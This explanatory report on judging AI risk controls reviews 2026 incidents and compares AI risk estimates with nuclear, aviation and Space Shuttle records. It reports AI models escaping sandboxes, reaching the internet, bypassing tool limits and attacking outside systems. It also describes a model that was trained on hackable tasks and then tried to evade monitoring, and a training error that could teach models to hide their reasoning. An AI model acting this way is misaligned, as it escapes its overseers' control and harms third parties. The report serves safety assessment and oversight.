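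AISI's tests had no barrier between the models and the internet, so their result is mainly evidence about how models behave when they have access, and belongs in the inherent score. The other two cases are evidence about controls. Models defeated OpenAI's closed sandbox, which is evidence about how likely that sandbox is to fail. Anthropic's evaluation environment was open by mistake, which is a failure of coverage.

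### How the incidents changed the misalignment rating

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that offensive hacking is not one of its four threat models and has no rating of its own. The misalignment rating was the closest one available for recording what the incidents had revealed.

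The Next Web reported from the published review that Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft, wrote that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. This disagreement helps explain why the rating is hard to interpret. Anthropic corrected its February weapons rating after finding that a specific control had been missing from some traffic. But it did not tie the higher misalignment rating to a new estimate for any control, so readers cannot tell what would have to improve for that rating to fall again.

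The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* claims that the incidents that raised the rating all happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. This is doubtful, because that rate applies to traffic inside the company, while the incidents of 30 July happened in an outside evaluator's environment and AISI ran its own tests. Sampling more internal traffic might not have caught any of them.

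Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. They are still useful for scoring because small violations are more common than large ones, which gives assessors more cases to learn from.

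### New safeguards at Anthropic

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones, while it added more layers of controls. A new classifier looks for models that probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike reading a sample of transcripts after a test, the classifier is a preventive control, because it blocks the action before it happens.

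The company also asked outside evaluators to run tests without internet access by default and to check this before every test. They should confirm that each task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for another way to finish it. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet, because that may turn out to be false.

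A search of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration errors that models had exploited, none of which led to outside damage. An assessor could take this as some evidence that the sandbox software is sound, but it gives little support for how staff configure it.

### Faults in training that weaken several controls

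Training is also a control, because containment matters less if training has made a model unlikely to misbehave. Training had faults too. In reinforcement learning, models learn by trial and error on tasks, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was creating these tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Some were broken, and others rewarded models for cheating. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer.

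Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. Several of Anthropic's monitors read that reasoning, so one training error could make a model more likely to misbehave and the monitors less likely to notice, which would be a common-cause failure.

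To see how much cheating in training matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed it. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better. The experiment shows that faulty tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused the July incidents, because Anthropic had concentrated the faults to make their effect visible.

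### OpenAI's conclusion about sandboxes

OpenAI does not publish a residual rating that the breach could have raised, so its response appears mainly in changes to its safeguards. It expanded its monitoring and tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

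The replay shows there would have been enough time to intervene. It is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a different attack, because OpenAI had built the system after learning exactly what happened in this one. A September incident was a better test because nobody had designed the monitors around it. During training, a model exploited an error in the network's configuration and reached the live internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, although one success cannot establish a detection rate.

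The same incident was a failure of containment, and it came two months after the Hugging Face breach had given OpenAI good reason to look for such gaps. The company suspended training for the rest of September and published draft guidelines for safer training at the end of the month. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include records that agents cannot alter and alerts that automatically pause a training run. Such records would have helped Anthropic find out what its unmonitored agent was trying to do. OpenAI also called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

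In October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead. The company had previously set teams of agents to try to escape their environments, and the agents exposed a series of weaknesses, as the Greek technology site InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

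There were practical objections to disconnecting models. An OpenAI security engineer had written in September that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that acted alone. Safeguards also required extra computing power, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put at about 20% during development.

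By November, OpenAI had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models" (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It now isolates models with sandboxes, virtual machines and barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and has its strongest models continually try to break the containment. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's alignment and controls in the surrounding system as the model gains wider access.

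More layers should lower the residual risk, but one advance in capability could weaken all of these layers at once, because a more capable model may be better at escaping a sandbox, misleading a monitor and recognising a test. OpenAI's practice of attacking the containment with its strongest models is useful because it tests the layers against the same advance, provided that the models doing the testing try as hard as a model attempting to escape would.

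### Failures without a denominator

These failures caused little harm and no catastrophe, so they do not directly show how likely a catastrophe is. They are better evidence about the assumptions behind the residual scores, because several controls that assessors had counted on were absent, partial or easier to defeat than expected.

The public record is also selective. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems, and gave less detail as a result. According to Mythos 5, the company could have published an abstract version of the incident it left out of its August report. Mowshowitz found the report moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst without saying so.

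Jurkovic and colleagues say they agreed to review the August misalignment chapter before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and so did not have the access those arrangements describe. They expect different terms next time, and outside reviewers may see more in future.

A company that searches hard for control failures and publishes what it finds will seem to have more of them than one that does neither. Anthropic says it disclosed the missing filters partly so that other developers would check for the same fault. By August no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web. That could mean the others had no such gap, that they had not looked, or that they had looked and kept quiet. An assessor who gave Anthropic a worse score than its rivals on this evidence would be penalising it for its candour.

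The way people discover failures also biases the record. An outsider reported the stolen API key, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems, and the deleted jobs revealed the unmonitored agents. People are less likely to discover failures that leave no victim and no visible damage, so the known cases probably make failures look easier to notice and less common than they are.

Most of the cases also lack a denominator, the total amount of use in which the failure could have happened. The 133 million unfiltered exchanges would be 1.3% of all traffic if Anthropic's models had handled 10 billion exchanges in those months, but 0.13% if they had handled 100 billion. AISI's ten runs in 122 have a denominator, but they come from one challenge with the safeguards off, so they cannot show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use. The case of the agents that deleted the jobs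 has no denominator because nobody knows how many other agents ran outside the monitors without breaking anything.

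## How predicted risks compared with accidents in other industries

Some older industries have a denominator for accident rates, which AI lacks. Nuclear operators count reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and airlines count flight hours. Engineers in these industries have also published estimates of how often accidents would happen with all safeguards in place. Comparing those estimates with actual accidents gives some idea of how far to trust a residual score.

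### Reactor accidents, predicted and observed

Nuclear engineers estimate accident rates with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event trees and fault trees, as Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree traces a safeguard's failure back to combinations of broken parts and gives the chance of failure at each branch. Engineers enter a failure rate for each part and add up the frequencies of the branches that end with damage to the reactor's core. The total, called the core damage frequency, accounts for the safeguards, so it corresponds to a residual likelihood.

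One of the earliest such calculations closely resembles the invented AI company's. In 1966, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. Raju (2014) cites this example in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* and then compares more recent estimates with the accident record.

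By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight accidents in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. That is one accident in every 1,906 reactor-years.

Manufacturers' estimates for new designs are far lower. Areva estimated a core damage frequency of about 1 in 1.4 million per year for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse estimated about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. If every reactor in the record had matched Areva's figure, the expected number of accidents would have been about 0.01 instead of eight.

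To see whether bad luck could explain the difference, Raju treats accidents as independent events with a constant rate λ. The chance of n accidents in T reactor-years is then:

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) ÷ n!

He first treats all values of λ as equally likely, then uses the record to update their probabilities. The probability that the true rate is as low as Areva's estimate is then about 5 in 10²⁴, or 3 in 10¹⁸ if the three Fukushima accidents count as one. He warns against treating such figures as precise.

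### Whether old and new reactors belong together

None of the eight accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000, and defenders of the estimates argue that newer reactors are safer. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) describes a broader version of this argument. After Three Mile Island, plants got full control room simulators and their own risk models, and after Fukushima, designers planned for longer periods of removing heat without mains power. Each accident therefore happened in a plant that differed from the ones before it, so there is no fixed population from which to calculate a rate.

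Raju tried to answer this by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience. The probability that Areva's estimate was right was still at most about 1 in 100 billion. But he assumed that safety had improved at most fiftyfold since the first commercial reactors, and Areva's estimate is more than 700 times lower than the average observed rate. A new design that was that much safer would fall outside his model, so the result does not settle whether Areva's estimate is right.

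In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) found some support for the industry in a larger dataset of 216 nuclear incidents and accidents, 104 of which cost at least $20 million. The rate of these costly events fell substantially from the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at around 0.003 per plant per year. However, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of the total cost, and the most extreme events have become worse. The researchers estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

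By contrast, Rose and Sweeting (2016) looked only at core-melt accidents and found little or no sign of learning. These accidents are so rare that a real improvement would be hard to detect.

Wheatley and colleagues limited their conclusions to the existing fleet because the newest designs had too little operating experience. The accident record therefore cannot confirm or refute Areva's figure. It is a better test of estimates for reactor types that have run for decades.

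The Rasmussen report, a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, predicted one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years. Raju's count of eight accidents gives a rate about ten times as high. Three of the eight, at Saint-Laurent and Chernobyl, happened in graphite reactors, which the report did not cover. Removing those three but keeping all the operating time gives one accident per 3,049 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima once as well gives one per 5,082, which is still about four times the predicted rate. This understates the gap, because the operating time still includes graphite reactors.

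Other counts also differ by much less than the gap between the record and the newest estimates. Rose and Sweeting give one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years, and *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years.

The Rasmussen report also noted that about 200 reactor-years had passed without fuel melting. At the rate Raju observed, there would still have been a 90% chance of that. Even before Three Mile Island, the Commission had said it did not regard the report's estimates of overall risk as reliable.

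Raju also concludes from suppliers' behavior that the nuclear industry does not trust its own risk figures. A 2010 Indian law lets a plant's operator recover some compensation from suppliers of faulty equipment, with total compensation capped at roughly 25 billion rupees. Officials at India's nuclear power company estimated that each Russian-designed reactor at Kudankulam has a 1 in 10 million chance of core damage per year. At that rate, the expected cost of covering the whole cap would be only 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, yet suppliers have resisted accepting the liability. Even if suppliers feared that a future government would ignore the cap, damage on the scale of Fukushima would add only about 1.2 million rupees a year to the expected cost at the same accident rate.

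### Safeguards that fail because of the accident

Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju supposes, for illustration, that each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

The generators were meant to supply power if the plant lost its outside supply. The earthquake cut that supply and also caused the tsunami that flooded the generators, so the same event made the controls necessary and disabled them. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that calculations of core damage frequency cannot account for dependence between a reactor's protections and the events that make them necessary. They conclude that the estimates tend to be too low.

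An AI company can make the same mistake even if its controls fail independently. In the invented example, the 2% yearly risk before controls includes attackers with different levels of skill. Suppose experts account for a tenth of that risk and get past all three controls half the time. They alone would contribute 0.2% × 0.5, or 0.1% a year, which is fifty times the company's total. The attackers most likely to build a working weapon may also be the most likely to defeat the controls, in which case a failure probability measured on average users would be too low.

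Some specialists in probabilistic risk assessment defend the method, according to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They say many studies cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, and that critics mistake these partial estimates for totals. That could explain some of the gap, but Areva and Westinghouse said that their figures included external hazards.

### Aircraft batteries and the Space Shuttle

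Raju's aviation example avoids the problem of combining old and new designs. Before its 787 aircraft entered service, Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. They vented smoke twice in the first 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of this happening two or more times in that period would have been about 1 in 74,000.

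Estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, described these estimates in an appendix to its report. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

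| Event | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage (Rasmussen report) | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 1,906 to 1 in 5,082 | 4 to 10 |
| Smoke from a 787 battery | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 1 in 26,000 | 385 |
| Loss of a Shuttle (managers) | 1 in 100,000 flights | 1 in 68 | About 1,500 |
| Loss of a Shuttle (engineers) | 1 in 100 flights | 1 in 68 | 1.5 |

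Two losses are too few to confirm the engineers' figure precisely. The true rate could plausibly have been from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. But if the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about one in a million.

The examples in the table show that a detailed estimate by experienced engineers can be wrong by a factor of ten or several hundred. The ratios are not a correction factor for AI risk estimates, since they come from well-known failures, and people rarely investigate parts that fail as seldom as their makers predicted.

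### A fire hazard rated "tolerable"

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct in a bay in the lower fuselage. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

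The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the aircraft already listed the fire hazard as Hazard H73. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the safety case but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. H73 was in both groups. BAE Systems gave the ministry's project team the impression that the work was complete, and the team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

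*Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a forum thread that reposted news from the inquest, reports that an August 2004 assessment rated an explosion in the bay "improbable". The officer who had led the assessment team admitted that the rating should have been higher.

The bay also had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not get into it. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained that the safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression, although fuel and very hot pipes were close together. Anyone who saw only the "Tolerable" rating would not have known that this control was missing.

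A single accident does not prove that a low rating was wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The way people produced the rating is stronger evidence against it. According to the review, they assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. They also had warnings, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. Few of the people who operated the aircraft knew the safety case existed.

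Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also recommended giving maintenance and operating staff a major part in writing them. Feakins and colleagues say the ministry later reviewed and rejected risk cases, and they also question recent proposals to use risk cases for AI.

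### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers have a stricter way to decide how much credit a control deserves. In layer of protection analysis, they start with one cause of an accident and list the controls that might stop it. A control gets credit only if it meets three conditions:

- It is independent of the original fault and of every other control that gets credit.
- It can stop the accident by itself and in time.
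- Someone can audit it, using tests and records, to confirm that it works.

An invented example shows how much the first condition can matter. A storage tank overfills about once every ten years because its level sensor fails. The control system should close the inlet valve, an alarm should prompt an operator to close it, and a separate switch should shut off the pump. The plant's owner gives these controls failure probabilities of 1%, 10% and 1%:

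0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one spill in a million years

But the control system and the alarm both rely on the broken sensor. Neither is independent of the original fault, so only the separate switch gets credit:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one spill in a thousand years

Engineers also cap the credit they give each type of control. They usually assign an ordinary control system a failure probability of at least 10%, however well it has performed, because a lower figure requires equipment designed and maintained to a stricter standard. In the example, the control system's 1% failure probability would have been too low even if the system had used a different sensor.

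Under the same rules, the AI company would have to show that its refusal training, classifier and monitoring fail independently. Otherwise, it would get credit for only one of them, and its yearly risk would be 0.2% instead of 0.002%. This could overstate the risk, since controls with shared weaknesses can still add protection, but the rule is meant to avoid giving credit for protection that may not exist.

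Layer of protection analysis works only for accidents that someone has thought of, so it could not have corrected the estimate for an access route that the assessment left out, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

Feynman described how NASA had drawn the wrong lesson from near misses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier Shuttle flights, before a seal of this kind failed on *Challenger*. On one of those earlier flights, the erosion went a third of the way to the point of failure, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

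The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead treats a near miss as evidence of risk. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme takes what went wrong at a plant and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage. For a lasting fault, it calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it existed. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

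In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressurised water. The lining held, and no accident followed. Inspectors also found that debris could have blocked the emergency cooling system after a large leak.

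Core damage would have required the lining to burst and the emergency cooling to fail. With invented figures of 20% for the burst and 3% for the cooling failure that might follow, the score would be:

20% × 3% = 0.6%

The Commission's own, more detailed analysis produced about the same total, 6 in 1,000. That is 60 times the Commission's goal of at most 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage estimates. A register of accidents alone would have had no entry for Davis-Besse in 2002.

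Analysts can also add up the scores to get a rough accident rate. If ten events with this score happened in 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number of core damage accidents would be 0.06, a rate of about one per 170,000 reactor-years. This method uses more information than waiting for an accident, but it misses faults that nobody discovers and relies on estimates of how well the remaining safeguards work. If those estimates ignore a weakness that the safeguards share, the near miss gets too low a score for the same reason that the original risk estimate was too low.

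Estimating how likely an incident was to become a catastrophe is harder for AI than for nuclear reactors. After a model escapes a sandbox, an assessor can list the further steps that would lead to a catastrophe, but has no equivalent of a reactor's event tree with measured failure rates. Two assessors' scores for the same incident could differ by a factor of a thousand. They could still compare incidents by how many working controls remained and whether anyone had tested those controls.

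### Failure data, changing designs and attackers

AI companies can copy these industries' calculations more easily than they can get comparable data. Plants have thousands of similar pumps and valves, and staff test them regularly, so engineers can count how often each type fails. They can use those counts to estimate the rate of an accident that is too rare to observe. In US aviation, for example, the regulator's limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to 114,155 years of flying by one aircraft. Engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to show compliance through testing alone.

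An AI classifier has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI because it is so uncertain and its outputs vary. They think other practices would transfer, such as keeping a hazard log and recording who accepts the remaining risk.

Frontier models also change much faster than reactors, with developers replacing them within months. The reactor record that Raju used took decades to build up and still contains too little experience to judge the newest designs. An assessor who combines several generations of models gets more data, but the objection to combining old and new reactors is stronger for AI, since a new model may be better at what its controls are supposed to stop.

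The largest difference is that some AI risks involve attackers. A person trying to misuse a model can test its filters, learn from each refusal and tell others what worked, whereas a tsunami's path does not depend on where a sea wall is lowest. A control's probability of failure can therefore rise after the company has measured it, even if the control stays the same.

Copies of an AI model are also identical, while each reactor is slightly different. This makes testing easier, because a weakness found in one copy exists in all of them, and the company can often fix them all at once. But an attacker who finds the weakness first can use it against every copy until the company fixes it.

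## How to score a control by the evidence that it works

Chemical engineers credit a control with reducing risk only if tests and records can confirm that it works. AI developers have no such agreed rule, so a company can assign a 10% failure probability to a filter that nobody has tested. Researchers, EU officials, British MPs and OpenAI have each proposed ways to tie decisions about risk more closely to evidence. They differ on who should judge the evidence and on whether the result should be a number.

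### Paired thresholds for danger and control

Campos and colleagues proposed the paired thresholds that Stelling and colleagues later used to judge companies' frameworks. Once a company has set its risk tolerance and measured how dangerous its model is, it can calculate how well the controls have to work.

Suppose that the tolerance for the threat pathway in the invented example is 0.01% a year. The largest fraction of attempts that the controls may let through is:

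tolerated risk ÷ risk without controls = 0.01% ÷ 2% = 0.005

The controls must therefore stop 99.5% of attempts. If a new model raises the risk without controls to 10%, they must stop 99.9%. Conversely, if the best available controls let 5% of attempts through, the company can build only models whose risk without controls is at most 0.2% a year. Campos and colleagues think developers are often in this position, because they have few ways to limit the most serious risks and can mainly vary what their models can do. A company that cannot reach the required control threshold must pause development until it can.

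A fictional rule for cyberattacks illustrates a pair of thresholds. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, the company must protect the model at a specified security level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Experts would have to estimate how much a model with that score helps criminals. Such links between test scores and harm are still hard to quantify.

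A company divides the tolerance among its risks. Ten pathways at 0.01% a year would together use up about 0.1%, although each would look negligible in its own row of a risk register.

Campos and colleagues propose indicators for three kinds of control:

- Containment indicators measure how hard the model is to steal. Outside auditors should check them.
- Deployment indicators measure resistance to misuse, for example by a score on a jailbreak test or the number of jailbroken interactions each month.
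- Assurance indicators apply to models that are already capable of serious harm, and measure the evidence that they will not cause it. One example is the share of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse engineer.

A monthly count of jailbroken interactions includes only those the company notices, and it would have been zero for Anthropic's contractors while their filters and logs were off. A company therefore needs a separate indicator for coverage. The assurance indicator is hard to use because nobody knows how to convert a percentage of reverse-engineered components into a probability of harm. As of early 2025, according to Campos and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated a process that could give strong assurance about a large language model.

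They recommend doing most of this work before the final training run begins. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a company that sets its thresholds early is under less commercial pressure to weaken them to meet a release date.

### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar process. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with their legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's rules for the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the legal obligations for these models.

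Companies that sign the Code set criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers, and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. They also estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached. These forecasts matter because a company that waits for a model to reach a tier may not have time to build the safeguards.

Before release, a company identifies and analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment from the first step. A company that installs a filter must therefore analyse the risk again with the filter in place before lowering its risk estimate. Under Commitment 4, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the company uses its judgement of whether the risk is acceptable to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using the model.

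Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of time or training computation, or when more users get access. They also consider serious incidents. When a company changes its framework, it must record the date, what changed and why. This record makes it easier to spot when a company moved a threshold just before a model would have crossed it.

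METR's (2025) template for frameworks that follow the Code lists "appropriate safety margins" alongside requirements for scientific validity. A safety margin is a gap between the estimated risk and the limit that allows for errors in the estimate. If the limit is 0.01% a year and the estimate could be five times too low, the company should proceed only if its estimate is 0.002% or less. The invented company's claimed figure would just pass, provided it is no more than five times too low.

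The Code's main weakness is that each company writes and justifies its own criteria. Two companies could set their tiers at different levels of danger and each consider its risk acceptable, although a regulator could compare their justifications if it saw both.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, after its agents had escaped a second time, OpenAI applied this idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper called for structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and said these would ideally be full safety cases.

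Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

Some of the guidelines resemble control indicators. For example, developers would track how often models recognise that they are in a test and set a level at which this blocks further progress. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

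Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out. One doubt is that the managers with a veto include heads of research, who may want the training run to continue. Campos and colleagues would separate review from decision-making, with a chief risk officer who challenges decisions but does not make them, and internal auditors who report to the board. OpenAI says that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee its decisions, which provides some of this separation.

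In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed capability threshold, InfoCom reported. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. They did not say in the proposal who would enforce the thresholds.

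OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. If perplexity measures capability poorly, a model could become dangerous before it reaches the threshold for requiring evidence about its controls.

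### Who decides what is acceptable

A safety case can show that a risk is below a limit, but not what the limit should be. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that this decision belongs to the government, which is accountable to Parliament. The first of the ten gaps it listed in British safeguards was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm.

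The House of Commons committee wants AISI to supply technical evidence and a separate regulator to enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit a release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers of high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence and give outside evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

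The committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Independent verification would help with the self-assessment, but only a common threshold would resolve the differences between companies. Without one, an auditor could correctly confirm that two companies had each met their own threshold even if one allowed ten times as much risk as the other.

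These are recommendations for a future bill, not rules in force. Soon after the report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risk. The government said in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

### The invented example with three scores

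None of these proposals gives a formula for turning a test result into credit. One cautious rule would be to enter the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the test, instead of the rate the testers observed or the company hoped for. Suppose the invented company now tests its controls and gets the results below. The last column gives the usual upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

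| What the company tests | Result | Observed failure rate | Rate to enter in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 6 of 20 attacks get through | 30% | 50% |
| Blocking classifier | 0 of 30 attacks get through | 0% | 10% |
| Account monitoring | Staff miss 3 of 10 staged attacks | 30% | 60% |
| Coverage | Controls absent from 9 of 300 sampled conversations | 3% | 5% |

The company had claimed 10% for each control. It keeps that figure for the classifier, the only control whose test supports it. The other two get much less credit, partly because they performed badly and partly because their tests were small. If the monitoring had missed 30 of 100 staged attacks, the observed miss rate would still be 30%, but the company could enter about 38% instead of 60%.

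With independent failures, the fraction of attempts that gets through is now:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.0785

This produces a third score to set beside the original two:

| | No controls | Controls as claimed | Controls credited by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction getting through | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0785 |
| Yearly chance | 2% | 0.002% | 0.16% |
| Chance over two years | 4% | 0.004% | 0.31% |
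| Likelihood band | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Score with impact 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Expected deaths per year | 200 | 0.2 | 16 |

The evidence supports a yearly risk about 78 times the claimed one, but the score rises by only one band. The controls still remove 92% of the original risk. An assessor who forgot to convert the yearly chance to the two-year period for malicious acts would put 0.16% in the lowest band and leave the score at 5.

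With a tolerance of 0.01% a year, the company could continue development if its claimed figure were used. The tested figure is about 16 times the limit, so the company would have to stop under the rule Campos and colleagues propose.

The company can also use the calculation to decide what to fix. Nearly two thirds of the remaining risk comes from the 5% of use that the controls may not cover. If the company closed that gap and could prove it, the yearly risk would fall to 0.06% and the score to 5. Halving the classifier's failure probability would lower the risk by only 18% and leave the score at 10.

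The third column still assumes that the controls fail independently. If they shared their weaknesses as fully as possible, every attempt that got past the classifier would also get past the other two. The fraction getting through would be 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.1), or 0.145, and the yearly risk would be 0.29%, less than double the figure in the table. For the controls as claimed, the same change would multiply the risk by a hundred. The original estimate depended almost entirely on independence, which the company had never tested, while the new one depends on it much less.

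The rule is pessimistic when it sets four quantities to their upper limits at once, because the true rates are unlikely to all be that high. But the limits assume that the test attacks resemble real ones. If they don't, even 50% could be too low for refusal training.

### The dispute over numbers

Campos and colleagues prefer a numerical risk tolerance. Because some harms are hard to quantify, they would let a company describe the harm in words as long as it gives a probability. Their example is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

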